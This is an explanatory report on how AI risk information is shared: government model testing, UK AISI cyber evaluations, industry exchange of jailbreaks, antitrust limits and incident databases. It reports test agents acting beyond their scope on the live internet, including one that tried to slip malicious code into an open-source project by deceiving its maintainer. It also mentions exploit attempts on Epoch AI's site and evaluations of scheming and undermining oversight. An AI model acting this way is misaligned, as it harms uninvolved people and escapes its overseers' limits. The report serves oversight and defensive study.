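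3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. It directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate the distribution of fixes. The clearinghouse could be the most useful part for software maintainers, who need to hear about flaws in their own code and have little use for a model's test score.

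The White House finalised the framework on 3 August. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the document was still unpublished on 10 September.

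There are good reasons to keep the questions in a hacking benchmark secret, but secrecy also hides mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on the developers for money. This would take extra time, but it would add a second opinion without making the benchmark public.

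None of these arrangements lets the testers stop a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier NIST agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. It warns that the order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to reveal the risks. It also warns that a government store of sensitive model details would be attractive to attackers.

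The government has other ways to act. According to the same report, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer may therefore wonder whether a bad test result will lead to a similar order, and could be less willing to volunteer its next model.

By November 2026 the American programme was still voluntary, and its testing centre was keeping a low profile. The Associated Press reported that one director had lost the job within days of being hired in April and that the next had resigned after a few months. Some critics feared that the White House, to which the centre's officials now informally report, would alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right, but the first concern matters more to outsiders, because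 a larger budget does not help them if the results stay private.

British testing of American models also depends partly on the US government. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models before release. It has since withdrawn that request, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Without early access, UK AISI can test a model only after its release, when attackers can also use it.

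### What a month of access can show

The British work with OpenAI in 2025 lasted about three months, close to the 90 days in the rejected draft and about three times the 30 days in the signed order. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations can achieve more than a single evaluation before release. The order allows a longer process, because developers can approach the government while a model is still in development, and the public release may come some time after the release to trusted partners. But if a developer offers only the 30 days, there is little time to repair a safeguard and test it again.

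Measuring a capability takes less time than repairing a safeguard, but a short test tends to underestimate what a model can do. If a model completes a certain attack in one attempt out of ten on average, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A test can also underestimate a model by limiting its computing power. UK AISI found that models got further on its cyber ranges when it let them work for longer, and it expected the improvement to continue beyond the limit it had set. A short test can therefore show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much weaker evidence that a model lacks one.

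Test results also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models exceeded both trends. This makes it useful that CAISI's agreements also cover tests after release.

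### A British test of hacking ability

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave outsiders a way to check Anthropic's claims. On the hardest capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

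The more realistic test was a cyber range called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which UK AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

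In May, UK AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos. The model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the difference between 3 and 6 is weak evidence of progress. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence, since no model had solved it before.

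In UK AISI's April test, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

People outside the agreement could use this immediately. UK AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep comprehensive logs. The law firm Stephenson Harwood explained the test to its readers and pointed out that UK AISI had run the same kinds of exercise since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models on equal terms. Anthropic could have published its own score, but customers could not have compared it as easily with the scores of competitors' models.

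Test results for closed models also give early warning about models that anyone can download. In July 2026 UK AISI published tests of these open-weight models and found that one trailed the frontier by four to seven months in hacking ability. Earlier open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. When testers publish a worrying result for a closed model, defenders may therefore have about half a year before a model with similar abilities is freely available. Testers do not need a developer's agreement to test an open-weight model once it is public.

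Other governments also benefit, because a small country that could not negotiate access to an unreleased American model can read UK AISI's findings for free. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested and that its work is becoming a blueprint elsewhere.

### When the test does the damage

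The harm from a test can also fall on people outside the agreement. In July 2026 UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, with the internet open and with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions outside the scope of the test, directed at real people and organisations on the live internet:

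| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence that real-world harm resulted, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

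The runs in the table were not independent, so they do not show that Mythos 5 misbehaves in about one run in five. One agent left messages and accounts behind, and later agents found and used them. Some of the tasks also contained errors that led the agent to believe it could not solve them within the rules. UK AISI could not establish how far the agents understood that their actions were real, and it warned against assuming that they would behave the same way elsewhere.

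The behaviour began on 25 July, and UK AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. UK AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. It then told GitHub, which hosts the project, worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted the people affected. It also arranged for METR to review the incident independently, although the two organisations were still settling the scope of the review.

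The incident is a strong argument against giving agents open internet access during a test, but a weaker one against testing itself, because UK AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. UK AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. These precautions make tests somewhat less realistic, since real attackers have internet access. But getting the government a slightly better measurement is a poor reason to expose the open-source maintainer, who never agreed to take part, to that risk.

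UK AISI used the report to warn other developers and evaluators. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Others who still run tests with old settings can now check those settings before something similar happens.

### Evaluators outside government

Private evaluators can look inside a company for longer than a government test usually lasts. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four of them, partly to meet its commitments under a White House accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI will give them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. The four have different tasks:

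- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models at OpenAI while they are in training.

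Apollo can see records of when OpenAI flagged behaviour or intervened. Near misses should appear in these records, but they may not become public. OpenAI has promised reports from the evaluators, but Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will also publish its discoveries. AI companies can also limit an evaluator's access or stop using it, as the Associated Press points out.

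A tester that doesn't ask for permission avoids this dependence. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling their developers, who therefore could not prepare. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that in less than 12 hours the GAO obtained information from each model that could be used to plan an attack.

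The GAO's method also has limits. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the GAO agreed with Anthropic that four tests were too few to be statistically significant or to compare the products. The investigators also added information from other sources and their own experience, so the plans do not show how much the chatbots contributed. A covert test is possible only once a product is on the market. The findings came out on 18 November, months after the tests, while a tester with an agreement can tell the developer the same day. Covert tests are therefore most useful for occasionally checking whether the safeguards that companies and government testers describe work in ordinary use.

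### Tools that anyone can reuse

A developer with no testing agreement, or a university with no access to unreleased models, can still use the testers' methods. UK AISI has released Inspect, a toolkit for building and running model evaluations, and in June 2026 it announced that it was releasing parts of the research software behind its own tests. That month it also published a benchmark in five languages that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. A small developer still has to pay for computing power but does not have to invent the method or write the software.

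Companies also supply such tools. On 1 December 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, developed with Microsoft and other partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes it as a set of shared risk definitions, evaluations and training methods for reducing the risks identified. NVIDIA promotes its own open models, so it has a private reason to pay for tools that make customers more comfortable with them. Such incentives can produce a best-shot public good without government money, although the supplier may give less attention to risks that its customers do not care about.

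One party's use of information normally leaves no less for others, but test questions are a partial exception. If a developer trains a model on published questions, by accident or on purpose, its score rises even if the model is no safer, and the questions become less useful to everyone. NIST's new evaluation platform therefore relies on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). ExecutiveGov describes the data as sequestered, meaning that NIST keeps it from the developers whose models it tests.

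Testers can publish the software, the scoring rules and a few sample tasks while keeping the remaining questions private. Anyone can then examine the method and build a similar test, but only someone with the private questions can repeat the original exactly. Even private questions eventually stop being useful. UK AISI expects that cyber ranges without defences will soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models, so it is building new ones with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

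## Exchange among developers

A jailbreak that works on one developer's model often works on competitors' models too, because companies build their models in similar ways. The developer that finds it can warn the others privately, without waiting for a government tester or publishing details that an attacker could use.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The FMF has been responsible for setting up a channel for such warnings since its launch in July 2023. It first tried this with material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its threat intelligence reports, the FMF helped notify researchers at the other companies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It also spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what they could exchange and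 what legal protection they needed. All the member companies signed the resulting agreement in March 2025.

Under the agreement, members exchange only findings about vulnerabilities, threats or capabilities of concern. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine purposes for which a recipient may use a finding. The examples on the right show how each purpose could apply to a new jailbreak.

| Permitted use | Example |
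|---|---|
| Safeguards | Adjust filters to block the jailbreak |
| Safe development of models | Generate similar requests and train the model to refuse them |
| Model evaluations | Add the jailbreak to the tests for every new model |
| Monitoring and detection | Search for users who are trying it |
| Threat detection and security | Build a profile of an attacker who relies on it |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check whether the company's own products are open to it |
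| Incident response | Plan what staff will do if an attack succeeds |
| Safety research | Study why it works |
| Safety guidance | Revise internal safety policies |

Suppose researchers at Anthropic find a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. They classify it as a vulnerability and send it through the FMF's confidential channel. A safety team at OpenAI tries the prompt on OpenAI's models. If it works, the team generates variants, trains the model to refuse them and keeps the prompt as a test for the next release. This makes OpenAI's users safer, though they never hear about it. OpenAI is not allowed to use the finding to advertise against Claude. But Anthropic would struggle to detect a subtler breach, such as using the finding to make a model more capable.

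The FMF calls the agreement voluntary and says it enables members to share. Its public descriptions mention no minimum contribution or penalty for withholding. A member that keeps an embarrassing finding to itself therefore appears to break no promise, and it may not face the threat of exclusion that could keep a club's members contributing.

The FMF deliberately kept the scope narrow, arguing that defined categories bring together the teams that build the fixes. With a vague mandate, members might send each other masses of material without context, or a warning might not reach the people who need it because nobody was assigned to receive it. A narrow scope also keeps members away from subjects that raise competition law concerns.

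The disadvantage is that some useful findings do not fit the categories well. For instance, Anthropic's PyPI incident came from a fault in a test set-up, whereas the FMF's examples of vulnerabilities are jailbreaks and other attacks on a model. Members may interpret the categories more broadly, but outsiders cannot tell because the agreement is unpublished.

Outsiders also cannot check the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their work on safer models. The FMF also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for dual-use requests, which can have a harmless or a dangerous purpose. But the update does not give the number of findings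 or describe any specific fix. The FMF could publish the number of findings in each category and the typical time to a fix without helping attackers.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May 2026 it was still exploring what to share with governments. In September 2026, the FMF's *Publications* page listed no new member since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and no announcement of government access. xAI and the Chinese developers therefore appear to have remained outside the forum.

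Other arrangements include different companies from the FMF. xAI, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the FMF, did not sign. xAI also lets CAISI test its models, so the US government may know about weaknesses in them that FMF members never hear of.

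### Two rivals test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more open kind of exchange in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and each relaxed some of its external safeguards to allow the tests. Both published their results that August.

| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
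| Subjects | Flattery, help with misuse, self-preservation, undermining oversight | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming |
| Favourable findings | o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better | Claude handled conflicting instructions well |
| Unfavourable findings | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse | Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and declined to answer up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy |

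Anthropic's favourable assessment of o3 is more credible than one from OpenAI would have been, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise the model. The scores are less reliable for ranking models, because each company developed its tests while working on its own models, and the tests may have been better at finding faults in some models than in others.

Customers and researchers could read all this for free, which they cannot do with information shared through the FMF. But the tests came too late to prevent the release of a flawed model. The companies called the exercise a pilot and did not announce a date for another round. Both have since released several newer generations of models. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With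 Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). Any further cross-testing that comes out of this work will benefit outsiders only if the companies publish the results again.

### Findings that help attackers

Because attackers can use a jailbreak too, the sender has to decide how far each finding may travel. Security teams often use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the sender attaches to a message:

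| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | Those people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

Developers can share one finding in several messages, each with its own label. Anthropic might send the exact wording of the nerve agent jailbreak as Red and a general description of the technique as Green. An Amber label would let a developer warn a hospital or bank that runs an agent on its model. The labels depend on trust, since a sender can rarely trace a leak.

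A sender can also delay publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The delay protects users for a while, and the deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. This approach suits AI models less well because a developer can update a model on its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. A published jailbreak may work on those copies for years.

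Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose a broader system called differential disclosure, in which the recipients depend on the kind of information:

| Information | Government | Developers that contribute | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods, coming training runs, planned uses | Yes | No | No |
| Test results, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
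| Safeguards and risk management | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An incident report under this system would describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's architecture, data and computing power. Rivals would learn from the failure without learning how to copy the model. Kolt and colleagues admit that safety information is hard to separate from commercially sensitive information, because a method for aligning a model can be both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

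Only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from others. This rule is meant to discourage free riding, but it needs a test of what counts as a contribution. Without one, a company could send trivial findings and collect valuable ones. The rule could also cut off the careless developers that most need containment warnings.

To protect reputations, some reports could go to developers and experts without the name of the company concerned, while the government would see the name. Anonymity would offer little protection in a group as small as the FMF, where a member receiving a report would know it came from one of five others. The type of test could easily reveal which one. Kolt and colleagues also suggest refundable deposits and legal protection as incentives to take part.

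The system would reach more people than the FMF does, but the public, customers and most software maintainers would still receive nothing. A private channel may even reduce publication. A participant in the forum discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggests that lawyers and communications staff may approve sharing research on extreme risks with other laboratories but not publishing it, because sharing is less likely to cause bad publicity. Private sharing is a gain if the research would otherwise have stayed secret, but a loss if the company would otherwise have published it.

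The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* says the Forum checks its material on AI and cyber threats for hazards before publishing it. The Forum also plans to distribute some tools privately because they are too sensitive to publish. Sensitivity is a good reason to withhold the wording of a jailbreak, but once a developer has fixed a vulnerable product, it does not justify withholding the fact that the product was vulnerable.

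### What competition law allows

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If two developers tell each other that they won't release their next models before June, neither has to hurry, and customers may wait longer for a better product. Customers lose nothing when developers tell each other how to block a jailbreak.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* (2026) treats sharing threat indicators, model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques as a lower antitrust risk. Discussing capabilities, release dates, training investment, deployment conditions and the pace of innovation carries more risk. "Capabilities of concern" is therefore the most sensitive of the FMF's three categories, since a developer that shares a model's high score on a hacking test to warn others also shows competitors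 what its product can do.

Companies already have some protection under competition law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce that law, stated that properly designed exchanges of technical cyber threat information were unlikely to raise concerns. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives limited protection to registered joint research, mainly by reducing the damages a court can award. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) calls this kind of protection only partial for companies that want to agree to develop AI more slowly.

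The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers developers the strongest legal protection. It exempts companies from federal antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators for security purposes, and it shields them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. An indicator can describe a way of defeating a security control, which might include some jailbreaks, but a finding that a model can help design a pathogen would hardly qualify.

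The Act is also temporary. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026, then extended it to 30 September 2026. A company that shares anything after that date has to check that Congress has renewed the Act again. Lawyers who have to keep checking this are likely to advise caution, even if Congress renews the Act every time.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of the most advanced models. He also wanted a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, compared such requests to "moat digging", and *How to Govern the Pacing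 of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request a ruse. Lehane said that OpenAI did not need a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety.

Senators have also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). A bill from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff would protect the exchange of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempted exfiltration (covert copying) by Chinese companies.

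The difference between exchanging findings and agreeing on how fast to develop matters a great deal. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most competition experts asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. One cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be unsafe, and the Court rejected this defence. An agreement between AI companies to slow down could meet the same objection.

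An exchange of jailbreaks is much easier to defend, and the FMF set one up without an exemption. That is reasonable evidence that existing law permits some sharing, though outsiders don't know how many useful findings the members' lawyers kept out. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole, who heads the FMF, asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Meserole also wanted to know when information a company volunteers to an agency could become public.

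Guidance leaves a serious gap because it only tells companies what the agencies intend to do. A private plaintiff can still sue, and a court may treat the guidance as only persuasive. The White House accord has the same weakness because a voluntary accord cannot change the Sherman Act, though the blogger thezvi, in *AI #188*, read it as permission for the laboratories to meet and agree on safety standards. A narrow law like the Banks–Schiff bill would help if it protects the sharing of findings and leaves release dates and the pace of development under ordinary competition law.

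### What cybersecurity companies learned about sharing

Computer security already has sharing centres, called ISACs, that do what the FMF now attempts for AI. Most serve a single industry. If a bank receives an email designed to steal an employee's password, for example, it sends the sender's address and the malicious link to the financial industry's ISAC. Analysts there check the report, remove the bank's name if the bank wishes, and pass the details to other members, which can block the address before they receive the same email.

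An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a club, like the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). A bank loses little by admitting that it received a malicious email, since every bank receives them, but an AI developer that admits its agents escaped from a test reveals its own failure. The success of an ISAC is therefore better evidence that developers will share jailbreaks and information about attackers than that they will share near misses.

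In Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a US government programme run by CISA, participants connect their computers to a CISA server, which distributes indicators such as suspicious internet addresses within minutes. AIS has few of a club's restrictions, since joining is free and participants can receive indicators without contributing any.

In September 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reported that AIS had fewer participants in 2022 than at any time since 2017. The number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The auditors attributed the drop in sharing partly to a federal agency that had stopped contributing because of security concerns. They also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

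The collapse fits the prediction that people will take from an open pool without adding to it, but does not prove that prediction, since the agency left for a different reason. It shows that a pool with many participants may depend on a few suppliers. If one large developer left the six-member FMF, the exchange could lose far more than a sixth of its findings.

The volume of indicators is also a poor measure of success. An earlier audit by the same inspector general found that the indicators AIS distributed often lacked the context participants needed to act on them. A defender can do little with an internet address without knowing what the attacker did from it. AI findings need even more explanation, because a jailbreak may work on one version of a model and fail on the next. Meserole therefore advised Congress to favour meaningful and actionable information over volume.

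### Whether AI needs its own sharing centre

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended creating an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) under the Department of Homeland Security, where critical infrastructure operators would share information about AI security threats. The best argument for it is that one model can serve banks, hospitals and power companies. Existing ISACs mostly divide companies by industry, so a warning about that model has to pass through many centres. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) includes the developers but none of these customers.

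In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. Dedicated systems for sharing information about threats, incidents and lessons ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. This supports better sharing, though not necessarily through a new information sharing and analysis center (ISAC).

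Meserole argued against creating entirely new channels. Many developers already have voluntary channels to the US government, and the FMF and the existing ISACs have relationships that a new institution would take years to build. As head of the FMF, he has an interest in this conclusion, but his argument about trust is sound. A developer that will show a working jailbreak to five competitors may refuse to show it to hundreds of companies, any of which could leak it. If an AI-ISAC attracted only harmless findings, security teams would have one more inbox to check when they already have too many.

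However, a hospital needs only a warning that names the affected product and the permissions to switch off, not the jailbreak itself. The FMF could keep the dangerous details among developers and send such warnings to the existing ISACs under a Green or Amber label. This would be cheaper and faster than founding an AI-ISAC. But it would work only if the FMF's members agreed to warn customers about faults in their own products, and they might prefer to repair a fault quietly. In that case, an AI-ISAC would also struggle to learn of faults, unless it could find them itself or the law required developers to report them.

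## Public incident databases

Public incident databases collect accounts of AI faults from victims' complaints, lawsuits and news reports. They can include faults that a developer repaired quietly, but they rarely contain information that only the developer has, because they collect these accounts without its cooperation.

Sean McGregor began the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2018 as a spreadsheet and opened it to the public in November 2020. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies kept repeating each other's mistakes with AI, while airlines had become safer by recording and studying their accidents.

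### How a news story becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a news story or other public document to the AI Incident Database (AIID) through a web form. An editor checks whether it describes an incident, which the AIID defines as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Near misses qualify, but only if somebody has made them public.

The editor then decides whether the event is new. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why this takes judgement. One news story reported that 54 Amazon workers needed treatment after a machine punctured a can of bear repellent, while another had a headline about 24 workers going to hospital. Both described the same accident in a New Jersey warehouse, so the AIID links them to one incident. If the editor finds no matching incident, the event gets its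 own number.

Next, the editor records who developed the system, who deployed it and whom it allegedly harmed. People and software add categories, such as the type of harm, and the entry goes online with links to its sources. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate project that uses language models to sort AIID reports under five classification schemes. Since nobody checks those labels by hand, MIT ran a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers.

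Russo and colleagues tried to automate linking reports to incidents, which editors still do themselves. They used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents and kept 475 reports for the final test. The best models turned each text into numbers representing its meaning, then ranked the incidents by how closely their numbers matched the report's. Using the full description as well as the headline raised the ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points. Such software could give editors a short list to check, but it would help less in recognising a new event, because every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database.

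### Three databases compared

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works much like the AIID but has a broader scope. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards.

| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public submissions and editors' research, mostly news | Public submissions, mostly news | Automated feed of news articles |
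| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm | Incidents and controversies | Incidents that led to harm, and hazards that plausibly could |
| Who decides | Editors | Reviewers | Language models |
| Fields include | Developer, deployer, allegedly harmed parties | Developer, deployer, country, sector, technology, purpose | Country, industries, AI-written reason for the label |
| Size | Entry numbers up to 1,828 in November 2026 | 905 entries in May 2024 | About 19,000 incidents and hazards in November 2026 |

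The AIAAIC figure is too old to use in ranking the databases by size. Agarwal and Nene (2025) report it in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, and they counted 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) on the same day. The other two sizes come from the AIID home page and the OECD monitor.

Agarwal and Nene submitted an incident to both AIAAIC and the AIID, then compared the data each made available. Only six fields matched: number, title, description, date, developer and deployer. The AIID had no fields for country or sector, and AIAAIC did not record the harmed parties in the way the AIID did. A researcher therefore could not learn from either database alone which groups AI harms in which countries. The OECD has since developed a common reporting format, but older entries do not automatically fit it.

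The databases also have very different inclusion rules. AIAAIC lists OpenAI's use of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, which is a copyright controversy and may not be an incident. The OECD monitor labelled an article about export controls on Nvidia's AI chips a hazard, on the grounds that people might evade the controls and misuse the chips. Because the monitor includes hazards like this one, its 19,000 entries are not a count of harmful events.

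The AIID publishes weekly copies of its whole database. AIAAIC, by contrast, offered a public spreadsheet but reserved its data on harms for premium members, which made that data a club good.

### The same events in two databases

AIID entry 1828 describes an incident in late October 2026, when AI agents run by Trajectory Labs, a company that builds safety tests, attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch had neither approved this nor been warned. The entry names both organisations and links to Epoch's report. It doesn't name the models or their developers, because Epoch had not verified which were involved and left them out. A developer reading the entry therefore can't tell whether its own model was responsible.

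Under the OECD's rules, the monitor should label such an event a hazard if the attempts did no harm, whereas the AIID counts a near harm as an incident. An OECD entry would also include the country, the industries and a written reason for the label, but the developer still could not tell from these whose model it was.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched both databases for incidents in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025. In the OECD monitor, limited to the United States, they found 8 for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD results, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

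The OECD monitor produces duplicates partly because it processes news in a moving window of four days. If a newspaper reports a death in March and a lawsuit over it in June, the monitor may record two events. The AIID's editors prevent many duplicates, but some AIID entries each describe thousands of cases. Because of two such entries, the estimated number of harms in the matching AIID entries rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

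### Why counts are not rates

Even a database without duplicates would not show whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because it does not record how often people use AI without harm. The following numbers are invented:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful events | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Harmful events per million uses | 100 | 50 | 100 |
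| Share that reaches the database | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Database entries | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Entries double in the second year even though the risk per use halves. In the third year the risk per use doubles, but the number of entries stays the same because journalists have lost interest.

Mengesha and colleagues found a similar pattern for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that US conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They also estimated that the number in which the chatbot responded badly grew by about two thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, even as the share fell from 60% to 33%.

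These estimates depend on figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT and use almost nothing from the incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to all chatbots. OpenAI had measured bad responses in conversations it described as challenging, so the true numbers may be much lower. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability at only 59% that use had risen while harm per use had not.

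Driverless cars allow a better check, since California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those reports with AIID entries from 2019 to early 2025. The AIID had at most 4 incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper also uses each source to sort the months into phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

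Some of the mismatch arises because the AIID series included supervised Teslas and a few incidents outside California. But anyone relying on the AIID alone would have missed most of the changes visible in the collision reports.

In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) uses driverless cars as an example of a technology that is spreading while getting safer per mile. Abraham and colleagues found fewer AIID incidents per million miles over time, but the decline was not statistically significant.

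### How incidents get left out
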